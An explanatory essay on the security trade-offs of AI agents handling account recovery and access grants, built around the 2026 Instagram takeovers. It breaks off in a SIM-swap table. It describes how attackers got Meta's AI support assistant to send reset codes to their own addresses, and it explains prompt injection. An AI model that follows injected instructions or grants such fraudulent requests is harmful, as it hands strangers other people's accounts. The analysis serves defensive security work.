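# Letting AI agents handle account recovery, access grants and other privileged actions: the security trade-offs

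## How account recovery and access grants work, and what an AI agent changes

Account recovery restores access for someone who can no longer log in normally, perhaps because they forgot a password, lost a phone or had their settings changed by an intruder. Web forms and help-desk staff used to do this work, but some companies now hand parts of it to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them change accounts, data or systems. Companies also use these agents to approve employees' requests for access and to run administrators' commands. These are all privileged actions, meaning that they change who can enter a system or what people can do there, or that they can cause serious damage. In April and May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool.

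### Who is asking, and what they may do

In computer security, authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes much the same distinction, and its first part illustrates authorization with an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent, even though it knows who the agent is, so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management.

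Account recovery is mostly an authentication problem. Owners are entitled to their accounts, so the difficulty is confirming that the person asking is the owner. A false accept grants a request that should have been refused, such as an impostor's reset, while a false reject refuses one that should have been granted, such as the real owner's.

### A second way into every account

Copes, in *Recovery and operations*, a course page for web developers, describes the "Forgot your password?" link as a second login system, and often the easiest way around a well-built first one. Suppose the owner can open an account with either a password plus a code from their phone, or a link sent to their email. An attacker needs only one of these and will choose the easier one. If an attack on the login succeeds with probability *p* and an attack on the reset with probability *q*, the attacker's chance is at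 least the larger of the two, so recovery is only as strong as the weakest proof it accepts. Y-Security's *Testing for Weak Password Change or Reset Functionalities* (2022), a copy of a guide for security testers, warns of this case, in which a reset bypasses multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof besides the password).

Requiring several proofs together makes account recovery more secure. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes web security guidance, rejects security questions as the only proof because attackers can often guess or look up the answers, but accepts them as an extra check alongside another method.

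OWASP says every user must have some way to recover their account, even if that means contacting the support team and proving their identity to staff. Services with an automated recovery form therefore often also have staff who can use some discretion, and an AI agent might take over those decisions. NIST, the US standards institute, expects recovery to be rare, less convenient than logging in, and in some cases slow.

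### An ordinary password reset

The emailed reset link shows what a recovery procedure has to preserve, whoever or whatever runs it.

1. Someone types a username or email address into a form. The site gives the same reply, after the same delay, whether or not the account exists, because a difference would let an attacker compile a list of real accounts. It also limits repeated requests, which could otherwise flood the owner's inbox. It does not lock the account, since anyone who knew a username could then shut its owner out. Merely asking must reveal nothing and change nothing.

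2. The server looks up the address registered for that account. The destination has to come from the account's own record, not from the person asking. NIST lets a claimant choose among several recovery addresses, but an address that the service has not already checked enters the record only after the account holder has returned a confirmation code from it.

3. The server emails a link containing a token, a long random string that stands in for the forgotten password. Copes gives the token a life of 15 to 60 minutes, a single use, and a tie to one user and one purpose. OWASP adds a warning about the link itself. Its web address should be fixed in the site's code or come from a trusted list, never straight from the "Host header", a field that arrives with the request and that the requester can forge. A forged header could put a genuine token inside a link to the attacker's server. Only someone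 who can read the registered mailbox should be able to present the token.

4. The person opens the link and sets a new password. The site changes nothing until it has checked the token. Afterwards it sends the person through the normal login instead of logging them in automatically, which also keeps any second factor in force, and it ends old sessions or offers to, so that an intruder who is already inside does not stay there. The token must buy this one change and no other.

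5. The site notifies the owner. Under NIST's rules the notice goes to addresses already stored in the account and explains what to do if the recipient did not ask for the change. If the only stored address is the one that received the recovery code, a letter must go out as well. The owner should hear of the change through a channel that the requester does not control.

This sequence requires very little judgment. The requester only names an account, and everything after that depends on the token and on records made earlier, so a convincing story doesn't help a stranger get in. But owners who have lost both their mailbox and their password can't recover their accounts this way, because all they have left is a story and perhaps some documents.

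### An employee's request for access

When an employee asks to use the payroll system, by contrast, the company usually knows who is asking, because the employee has logged in, and must decide whether the job calls for the access. The request specifies a system, a level of access and a reason. A manager or the system's owner approves or refuses it. If it is approved, a program adds the permission, and should grant only what the approver saw. The approver needs authority over the system. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

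Access should also end when it is no longer needed, so companies review old permissions from time to time. Microsoft's review tool, for example, can recommend that the reviewer deny access to anyone inactive for 30 days or more.

The approver should not be the requester. This rule applies separation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive operation so that no one person can complete it alone. Clark and Wilson made the practice central to their 1987 comparison of commercial and military security policies. According to *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge summary, they argued that most businesses care more about keeping their records accurate than keeping them secret, and that a stock list or ledger stays accurate partly because nobody may carry out certain sequences of steps alone. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* describes a related principle, separation of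 privilege, in which a lock needs two keys with different holders, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Having two reviewers does not by itself provide this protection. Microsoft's tool records the most recent answer, so if Alice approves a request and Bob later denies it, the system records Bob's denial. By the same rule, a late approval would override an earlier denial.

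### How a model comes to act, and on whose authority

A language model only produces output, so other software must run any operation it requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. When the conversation seems to call for a tool, the model outputs a structured request, such as "send reset link" with an account name filled in. The developer's program runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead.

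Ordinary code therefore always carries out a model's request, and developers can add fixed checks to that code whose results the model cannot change. The tool's design also matters a great deal. If "send reset link" takes only an account name and the program looks up the address, the link goes to the registered mailbox whatever anyone types to the model. If the tool also takes an address, the account's safety depends on which address the model supplies, unless the program checks it against the record.

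The program that runs a tool also has to log in to the mail system or the account database with someone's account. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, supports two arrangements, both on by default. The agent can use the stored credentials of its "maker", the person who built it, but then people who chat with it may be able to do things that only the maker's account permits. Or each user can sign in, which limits the agent to what that user is already allowed to do. The second arrangement is much safer, but it prevents agents from running on a schedule with nobody present.

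An account recovery agent cannot use the safer option of acting with the user's own permissions, because a locked-out user cannot log in to delegate them. It has to act on the company's authority, which covers every account it can service, at the request of someone whose identity has not yet been verified. An agent that grants employees access has a milder version of this problem, because to grant access, it needs authority that the requester lacks.

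### Four degrees of delegation

Companies differ in how much of that authority they give the model. At the lowest level, the model only explains the procedure. For example, a support chatbot with no tools can tell a locked-out user where to find the reset form. It can give bad advice, but it cannot change an account.

An AI agent can also propose an action and leave the decision to a person. Microsoft says its Access Review Agent goes through employees' existing permissions and recommends approval or denial with a written justification, which a human reviewer then discusses with it in a chat window. According to Microsoft's training material, the agent reads data and saves its recommendations under its own identity, while the final decision is recorded under the reviewer's. In a statement in Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID Gets AI-Powered Tool to Streamline Access Decisions*, Microsoft said that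 a deterministic scoring mechanism produces the recommendation. The language model writes the justification and conducts the chat.

Letting an agent decide requests goes a step further, but the agent doesn't also have to carry out its decisions. Suppose a company lets a model approve or deny requests to join shared folders, while a separate program adds the new members. If that program accepts only a yes or no on a request already on file, a deceived model could wrongly approve or deny a request, but it couldn't make the program do anything else.

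Finally, a model can decide and execute. Meta advertises a support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that can "take action for you" as well as explain, and lists password resets, changes to contact information and help with regaining access. For logged-out users, the group that matters most for recovery, Meta began with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's description does not specify which decisions the model makes and which are left to fixed checks. This matters because an assistant whose reset tool enforces every condition of the emailed link differs little from the old web form, apart from the chat interface.

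### The confused deputy

Programs with more authority than their callers caused security problems before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers had given its compiler, a program that users ran to translate their code, permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing records were lost.

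A confused deputy is a program whose caller gets it to use authority that the caller lacks. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its caller and its licence, but had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Its code was correct until somebody added the licence. Extra rules about who could open which file did not fix this, because each rule tended to create a new security hole or break a legitimate program. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file without already having it.

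Account recovery closely resembles this case. A stranger names an account, and the agent has authority over every account. The emailed token works rather like one of Hardy's capabilities, since it identifies one account and grants permission to change its password.

Two more principles from *Basic Principles of Information Protection* affect how much damage such a deputy can do. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the authority its present task needs. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder meant the recovery of a computer system, but a lost account is a similar exceptional state in which designers may be tempted to relax the usual checks. They also noted that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which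 account recovery lacks.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains why agents make both principles harder to apply. A conventional program follows paths its programmers wrote, but an agent chooses its path as it goes, so nobody can know in advance exactly which permissions a task will need. One action can also trigger effects in several other services, and a permission that is valid at one boundary may not be valid at the next. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent's tool list shows only what it can call, not what it is authorized to do.

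In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize least privilege. For a user's request *q*, *T(q)* is the smallest set of actions that fulfils it, and any action the agent takes outside *T(q)* is "privilege escalation". They acknowledge that *T(q)* is often unknown beforehand. Account recovery adds another problem. If an impostor asks to reset someone else's password, the reset is inside *T(q)* because it fulfils the request. Least privilege can stop the agent from going on to read the owner's messages, but it can't stop the agent from resetting the password for the wrong person.

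### Prompt injection

An attacker can also try to change what the agent is working on. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside demonstrated it on OpenAI's GPT-3. Goodside's prompt asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt, and the model printed it. Developers were building software by joining their own instructions and a user's text into a single string, and nothing in the string reliably marked which part the model should follow.

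Willison compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent that by passing the data separately from the command, so the database never runs the data as code. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

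An attacker can also give the model instructions without talking to it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and they take effect when the model reads it. A support agent that opens attachments or looks through old tickets is exposed to this attack no matter who started the conversation.

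David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, connects this to Hardy's compiler. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the consequences.

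An attacker can fool a recovery agent without prompt injection. For example, an impostor may claim to own the account and to have lost access to the old mailbox. If the operator's procedure accepts that story as proof, the agent may follow the procedure exactly and still hand over the account. A filter for injected text wouldn't catch this, because the impostor's message contains no instruction that conflicts with the operator's.

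People who take these risks seriously disagree about what to do. Some would let agents act on accounts directly, because agents are available at any hour and can fix problems that a help page only describes. Others would keep models out of identity decisions altogether, because anyone who can put text in front of a model may be able to steer it. A third group would let models review requests, but only within limits that fixed checks enforce, and would send doubtful cases to a person with the authority to decide.

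## The Instagram account takeovers of April and May 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that its AI support assistant would serve all Facebook and Instagram accounts and be able to reset passwords. Within weeks, attackers were using an AI-assisted recovery tool on Instagram to take over accounts. Meta has explained what went wrong in letters to state attorneys general and in a notice to users. Journalists have added details from the attackers' posts, victims and internal Meta documents.

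### The missing check

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to the attorney general of Nebraska, attributes the takeovers to a bug. People locked out of Instagram could ask the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address they supplied was not the one registered for the account. Because of the bug, it did not properly compare the two addresses and emailed the link to the address supplied. The recipient could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The person asking could choose any destination, unlike in an ordinary emailed reset, so having the link no longer showed any connection to the owner.

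Meta says it discovered the flaw on May 31. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated June 12, Meta told users that the flaw may have let someone reset their passwords between April 17 and May 31. An intruder could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, and in some cases entered a connected Facebook or Threads account. Meta told Nebraska it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had viewed.

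### What the attackers asked for

Much of the public evidence about the method comes from a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the attacker in the video used a VPN to appear to be connecting from near the target's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the AI support assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password.

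The video is the attackers' own advertisement, but it has some independent support. The inbox it showed was public, and TechCrunch verified that the code had arrived there, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*.

The code proved only that the attacker could read the new mailbox. Checking this makes sense when a logged-in owner changes their address, because it catches typing errors, but it doesn't show that the person asking owns the account. The attacker's use of a VPN suggests that the system also considered location. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* points out that Meta had promoted its AI in March as a defence against takeovers, saying it would detect suspicious changes of location. An attacker who appeared to be in the owner's home town would not have triggered that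 alarm.

Some of the attackers wanted an audience and posted pro-Iranian messages on the account of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Others wanted the usernames. Short names and common words, which Instagram's earliest users claimed, have a resale market, and the hackers behind the video said the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, also linked the method to takeovers of Sephora's account and the dormant Obama White House account.

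Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but denied that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

### How many accounts

The most precise figure, 20,225, comes from Meta's filing with the attorney general of Maine. It is probably an upper bound on the accounts that outsiders entered through the flaw, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) presented it as a minimum, saying that Meta had notified at least that many people. In a letter to Nebraska, Meta counted 37 "potentially impacted" users in the state. These were people whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized party had "likely accessed". Meta called this count an upper bound because the owners themselves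 may have made some of the logins. The Maine letter shares much of the Nebraska letter's wording, so Meta probably arrived at 20,225 the same way.

The New York Times reported a larger number, citing internal Meta documents that listed roughly 34,000 affected accounts (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). Attackers breached 20,000 of these, presumably the Maine figure rounded down, and took and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts.

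Isaac and Tan don't define "affected". The remaining 14,000 or so may be accounts where someone obtained a reset link, or even changed the password, but never got in. The accounts whose usernames were changed are probably among the 20,000, because changing a username normally requires logging in. If so, about one in six of the breached accounts had its username changed.

The internal documents don't settle the argument about the Obama account. Isaac and Tan cite it as an example of the flaw, but the two victims they name from the documents are the Space Force official and SimpliSafe, a home security company.

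### When the takeovers began and ended

Other reports put the start before or after April 17. Isaac and Tan write that hackers discovered the bug in May, but a photo caption above their text gives March. The Decoder reports a claim that the method first appeared in Telegram channels in late March. Based on Telegram messages that 404 Media had reviewed, Tangermann (2026) wrote on June 1 in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that the flaw was already several months old.

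These dates may refer to different events. One group could have found the flaw in March and kept it private, and another could have found it in May and published it. April 17 is the best date for the first takeovers, because Meta has records of which resets the tool sent and where. That date doesn't show when someone first found the flaw.

The end date is also uncertain. Meta says it disabled the tool on May 31, the day it identified the attacks. KrebsOnSecurity reports that instructions began to spread on Telegram that day, so Meta may have learned of the flaw from the publicity rather than from its own monitoring. The Decoder dates both the wave of prominent takeovers and Meta's emergency fix to Friday, May 29.

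On Monday, June 1, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the problem had "already been fixed". The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web, which cited TechCrunch's reporting. Neither is very strong evidence that the problem persisted, because an owner who noticed the loss on Tuesday could have lost the account on Sunday, and people selling stolen usernames benefit if buyers think more are coming.

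The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), a blog post updated through the first week of June, alleges more specifically that Meta removed the feature from the visible app but left the interface behind it reachable, so attackers could call it directly. Its evidence is an image taken from X. Meta told Nebraska that it had removed the vulnerable code path from production, which would rule this out.

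### Whether two-factor authentication held

Several early reports said the attackers got past two-factor authentication. Quartz (2026) reported that they did so by having the assistant swap the account's email address, The Decoder wrote that they bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, and The CyberSec Guru put the claim in its headline.

Meta and the attackers both contradict this. Meta wrote in its letter that the logins were limited to accounts without two-factor authentication, and the hackers who released the video said, according to KrebsOnSecurity, that their method failed against any account that had it. This limit is probably real, because Meta has an interest in making the damage look small and the hackers have an interest in making it look large, yet they agree on it. KrebsOnSecurity concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of two-factor authentication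 Instagram offers, would likely have stopped the attack.

The early reports may have confused two different codes. Tangermann, for example, wrote that changing the email address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor authentication. In the video, the attacker receives and uses a code, but that code only confirmed the new address. The second factor comes later, when someone tries to log in with the new password, and it goes to the owner's phone or another device that the attacker doesn't have.

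Meta's count of 20,225 accounts is not evidence for two-factor authentication, because it covers only users who didn't have it and would have left out any protected account that an attacker had entered. The protection may also have been incomplete. A second factor stops the login, but nothing in Meta's letter indicates that it stopped the password reset, so some owners of protected accounts may have found that their old passwords no longer worked.

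Another claim about the method has much weaker support and should count as unconfirmed. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, reports that attackers sometimes ran into an automated identity check and beat it by using AI video generators to turn the victim's public photos into fake selfie videos. Neither Meta's letter nor KrebsOnSecurity's description of the video mentions such a check. The CyberSec Guru's reports of further exploits, including one that supposedly used hidden characters to make the assistant change usernames, should also count as unconfirmed.

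### Was the AI agent at fault?

Meta told the states that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Stone told the Times that some of Meta's internal back-end checks had failed, but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Outside experts described the failure differently from Meta. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), Brian Westnedge of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift called it a "foundational architecture failure", in which Meta had given the model privileged actions without matching access controls. He and Meta agree that the missing control belonged outside the model. They disagree about whether a company can call an AI tool sound when the checks behind it are flawed.

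It helps to vary the email check and the model's behavior separately. Suppose an attacker who cannot read the owner's mailbox asks for a reset link to be sent to a new address. The email check either works or is missing, and the model is either cautious about such requests or complies with them.

| | Cautious model | Compliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Email check works | No takeover. The model refuses, and the code would reject the request anyway. | No takeover. The model passes the request on and the code rejects it. |
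| Email check missing | Takeover only if the attacker finds a story or a wording that the model accepts. | Takeover on request, if the account has no two-factor authentication. This is what happened on Instagram. |

A working check would have blocked this attack whatever the model did, which supports Meta's diagnosis. The company could have stopped the takeovers by repairing one comparison, without retraining the model or changing its instructions. An ordinary software test could also have caught the bug before release by requesting a link to an unregistered address and confirming that the system refused.

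Without the check, the service depends on the model to refuse fraudulent requests, and the model's caution is a poor substitute. If a model refuses a fraudulent request with probability *r* and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries *n* times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − *r*ⁿ. For a model that refuses 99% of the time, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a service can limit how many it allows. But attackers also learn from each other's failures, and on Telegram they were sharing wording that had already worked.

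How well even a very careful model could have done depends on what information it had, which Meta has not disclosed. If the registered address was in the model's input, the model could have detected that the new one was different, though a line of ordinary code does that comparison perfectly. Without the registered address, the model had only a username, a request, the new address and perhaps a rough location. A real owner locked out of their old mailbox would have supplied the same things, and would have been in the right place without needing a VPN. The model could have refused both people or required more proof from both, but it would have had no way to tell them apart.

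Reuters also reported that experts classed the attack as prompt injection, and The Decoder agreed. The term may not fit, since the publicly reported messages contain only a false claim of ownership and a request that sounds like routine support work. If Meta had instructed the model to refuse unregistered addresses and the attackers got it to ignore that instruction, then the model failed too, and "functioned as intended" is hard to defend. If the model had no such instruction, the attackers didn't need to override anything. In both cases the system was a confused deputy, because it used its own privileges on behalf of people who lacked them.

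### Resetting a password or replacing an address

Meta's description and the attackers' video differ in a way that affects how much the email check would have achieved. Meta describes a person who asks for a reset link and supplies the wrong address. In the video, the attacker asks the assistant to link a new address to the account. Even in a legitimate request of that kind, the new address would not match the registered one, because the purpose is to replace it.

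Meta advertised that its support assistant could change contact information. If the company wanted the recovery tool to do this for locked-out users, requiring the addresses to match would have blocked every such request, including the honest ones. The tool would have needed some other proof of ownership, and the flaw would lie in the design of the procedure as well as in its code. If Meta never meant to offer this to locked-out users, a single missing address check explains the whole incident.

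Meta's letter supports the simpler explanation, because the company states that the system should have rejected unregistered addresses. It's also possible that the assistant described its action loosely in the chat, and that "linking" the address meant only sending a code and a link to it. Screenshots in Whittaker are consistent with this, since they show someone asking the assistant to send a verification code to an unregistered address. But Meta has not published the tool's definition or the model's instructions, so outsiders can't check which operation the model called.

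The words "functioned as intended" are therefore true in a fairly narrow sense. The assistant took a request, passed it on and relied on the code behind it to refuse anything improper. A web form missing the same check would have been just as easy to abuse, and some human support staff would have fallen for the same story. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity that AI bots are as eager to help as human support employees and as easy to trick. Critics of AI agents conclude more broadly that a model should not have this authority at all.

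### Meta's response

Meta says that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link that had come through the faulty path. Otherwise, an attacker who already had a link could still have used it after the tool was disabled. Meta also put all potentially affected accounts behind a security checkpoint that required authentication, and told their owners to reset their passwords.

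Recovering an account was much easier for some owners than for others. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that reinstating hers took about 5 to 10 minutes, while other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person.

Stone, speaking for Meta, said on June 1 that the issue was fixed. On June 5, however, Meta wrote to Nebraska that it would fix the authentication check before relaunching the tool. The check was apparently still broken then, and Stone probably meant that attackers could no longer reach it. On June 12 Meta told users that it had fixed the bug. Neither the June 5 nor the June 12 document gives a date for the tool's return. Meta also promised to review similar recovery procedures across its platforms.

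Internally, Meta decided against a wider shutdown. "We agreed to leave all products on", according to one of the documents that Isaac and Tan saw, "and to pause one ongoing experiment", which was listed as "IG Forgot Password Chat". All other entry points were to remain available. This seems inconsistent with what Meta told the states, which was that it had disabled the AI-assisted support tool. The most likely explanation is that the tool and the experiment were the same thing under two names, but Meta has not confirmed this.

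Leaving the other products on is reasonable if Meta is right that the fault was confined to one path. It is riskier if other paths also assume that later code will check what the model passes along. Meta promised a review to find out, but chose to keep the products running in the meantime. It had commercial reasons to do so, because it credits its agents with helping more people recover hacked accounts and was starting to sell a similar "business agent" to other companies.

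Reuters reported that the attack sent Meta's shares down more than 5%. Meta objected to calling the incident a data breach because, it said, nobody had broken into its own systems. That may be accurate, but the intruders didn't need to break in because the recovery tool emailed them working links.

Owners of hijacked accounts may have trouble getting compensation. In January 2026, William Orrick, a federal judge in California, dismissed a proposed class action by Facebook users who said Meta had failed to protect their accounts from hackers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026), he found that the users had not identified any promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken, but allowed them to file an amended complaint. The Instagram victims could point to a more specific failure, because Meta has acknowledged in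 writing that its own system sent the reset links to the wrong people.

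## The case for letting AI agents act on accounts

Long before the Instagram takeovers, people who lost a Facebook or Instagram account complained that they couldn't get anyone at Meta to help them. Supporters of AI agents start from complaints like these and compare an agent with the support that owners get now, which is often slow or absent, and with the human staff whom impostors have repeatedly fooled. Much of this case comes from Meta, which has a product to promote, but some of the evidence comes from other sources.

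### Owners who reach nobody

In March 2024, 41 attorneys general wrote to Meta about stolen and locked accounts. Their letter, the National Association of Attorneys General's *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), quotes a Facebook user of 15 years who lost the account in 2022 and spent two years sending letters, phoning and filing appeals without a reply. Another user lost a business page after a hacker ran inappropriate ads on it, and heard nothing after sending Meta an ID and a completed form.

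New York's attorney general received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023, then 128 in January 2024 alone. In Vermont, North Carolina, Illinois and Pennsylvania, complaints rose by between 256% and 740% from 2022 to 2023. These counts include only people who complained to a state official, so they don't measure how many account owners get stuck. The attorneys general noted that the increase came around when Meta laid off about 11,000 employees, but they weren't certain the two were connected. Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system* reports that some users found small claims court a more reliable way to get help than Meta's automated support.

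An ordinary reset link doesn't help many of these people. One told the attorneys general that the hacker had changed both the phone number and the email address on the account. Once a thief controls the registered address, the rule that normally protects the owner protects the thief. To return the account, a company has to check the account's history as well as its current details. It might find, for example, that the address was changed last night from an unfamiliar device after staying the same for ten years.

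A fixed check can handle the simplest version of this problem by letting whoever holds the previous email address reverse any recent change. It can't do much for someone who has also lost the old mailbox, or whose account Meta disabled because of what the hacker posted. In those cases, a person or an agent has to read the owner's explanation and compare it with the account's history. Human staff can do this, but a free service with billions of users has too few of them. This is probably the best argument for an agent, because the owners it would help currently have almost no alternative.

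### What an agent could do better

The most obvious advantage is availability. Meta (2026) says its support assistant works around the clock, typically responds in under five seconds, and covers support topics in every language that Facebook and Instagram support. A call center would struggle to match that, particularly in languages with few speakers. But the five-second figure measures only how quickly the assistant replies, not how long it takes an owner to get the account back. Meta also says that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience, but "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all, and people who gave up may have been less likely to leave feedback.

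Supporters also expect an agent to be more consistent than a support team, since it doesn't get tired or skip a step at the end of a shift. This is only partly true of language models, which can respond differently to the same request when it is worded differently. The consistency comes mostly from fixed checks, which work just as well when a clerk or a web form handles the request. Consistency is therefore a stronger reason to automate recovery than to use a language model for it.

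A model may have a clearer advantage in combining signals. Meta describes an AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a password change and edits to the profile. A human reviewer would probably have thought any one of these harmless on its own. A recovery agent with the same ability could help the owner whose address changed last night, because it could recognize the change as part of a theft.

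But the system in Meta's example enforces content rules and is separate from the support assistant. Meta presents the example as a promising result from early tests but doesn't say how often the system wrongly flagged a real owner. An owner who moves abroad, changes their password and updates their profile produces the same three signals. Attackers can also fake some signals once they know a system relies on them, as the Instagram attackers apparently did with their location.

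### Meta's recovery figures

In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, first published on December 4, 2025, Meta said that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide over the previous year. It also said that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada.

Together, these improvements could have a large effect. Suppose hackers used to take 1,000 accounts and half the owners recovered theirs, leaving 500 who did not. With 30% fewer hacks and a 30% higher recovery rate, hackers would take 700 accounts and 65% of the owners would recover them, leaving 245 who did not. The number of owners who permanently lost an account would fall by about half.

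Meta doesn't give a starting rate, so the 50% is invented. A relative rise of 30% could take recovery from 10% to 13%, which would help 30 more people in every thousand, or from 60% to 78%, which would help 180 more. The two figures also cover different populations, one worldwide and the other in two countries.

Meta doesn't define a successful recovery either. A company can raise its recovery rate by recognizing more owners, or by accepting weaker proof from everybody, which also lets in more impostors. If Meta counts every completed recovery as a success, some recoveries by impostors would raise the figure. A useful report would give both the share of real owners who got back in and the share of recoveries that went to the wrong person.

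There was no comparison group, and Meta changed many things in the same year. It introduced better text and email alerts about risky activity, improved its recognition of familiar devices and locations, added an optional selfie video for verification and brought passkeys to Facebook. (A passkey lets someone log in with a fingerprint, face or device PIN.) Hackers may also have changed their targets. Any of these could have changed the numbers, and several of them involve no language model.

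The support assistant can't have contributed much to the improvements. In December 2025, a Meta spokesperson told Engadget that it was still in the "early stages of testing" on Facebook and available only to some users. Meta credits "AI" with the improvements, but that could mean systems that score logins for risk as well as an agent that talks to users and resets passwords. The figures are reasonable evidence that Meta's account security improved in 2025, but they provide almost no evidence about letting an agent act on accounts.

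Meta could have produced better evidence as it gradually extended the assistant to people who couldn't log in. It could have randomly assigned similar cases to the assistant or the old process, then compared how many owners recovered their accounts and how many accounts went to someone else.

### A randomized experiment at Alibaba

Alibaba ran an experiment of this kind in general customer support, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment included 647 support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, in August 2024. For the first two weeks, all of them handled every chat themselves. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that dealt with standardized problems, while the other 345 carried on as before. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the two periods,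 using data from 680,676 chats.

The agent shortened chats. It had little effect on how often customers came back within seven days about the same problem, which suggests that it resolved problems about as well as the workers did. But customers rated the kinds of chat it handled substantially lower. The workers supervising it could give more attention to their other chats, and across all chats, service became faster without a material change in quality.

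The agent did well on speed, but its other results were mixed. The conditions also favored it, because Alibaba gave it only standardized problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats, and assigned a worker to supervise each one. However, Alibaba built the system in May 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then, so a current agent might earn better ratings.

When a monitoring program passed a chat from the AI agent to a human worker because the problem was beyond the agent, the worker usually maintained the quality of the service. Workers did less well when the program passed them a chat because the customer was already frustrated. Wang and colleagues found that workers sent fewer messages in those chats and did less to find information or propose solutions. Someone who has just lost an account is likely to be frustrated from the first message, so human backup for a recovery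 agent may work worst for the people who need it most.

The Alibaba experiment can't show whether an agent can safely make identity decisions, because its measures would miss a false accept. An impostor who gets into someone's account has no reason to contact support again within seven days and might well leave a five-star rating, so the theft would look like excellent service. Any company that judges a recovery agent only by speed, repeat contacts and satisfaction would miss these thefts too.

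### How often people let impostors in

The argument for agents also relies on the poor record of human staff. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton (2020) tested whether phone companies would move a customer's number to a new SIM card at an impostor's request. This is an account recovery problem because customers who lose a phone need the same service. It also puts other accounts at risk, since whoever controls the number receives the login and reset codes that websites send to it. The team found 17 websites where someone who controlled a user's phone number could take over the account without a password.

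The researchers opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US carriers, and used them for at least a week to build up a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called each carrier and said their SIM card seemed faulty but they had a new one to try. They played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a question, they claimed to have forgotten or gave a wrong answer. The carriers moved the number to the new SIM in 39 of the 50 calls.

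| Carrier | Successful swaps in 10 calls | How the caller got through |
|---|---|---|
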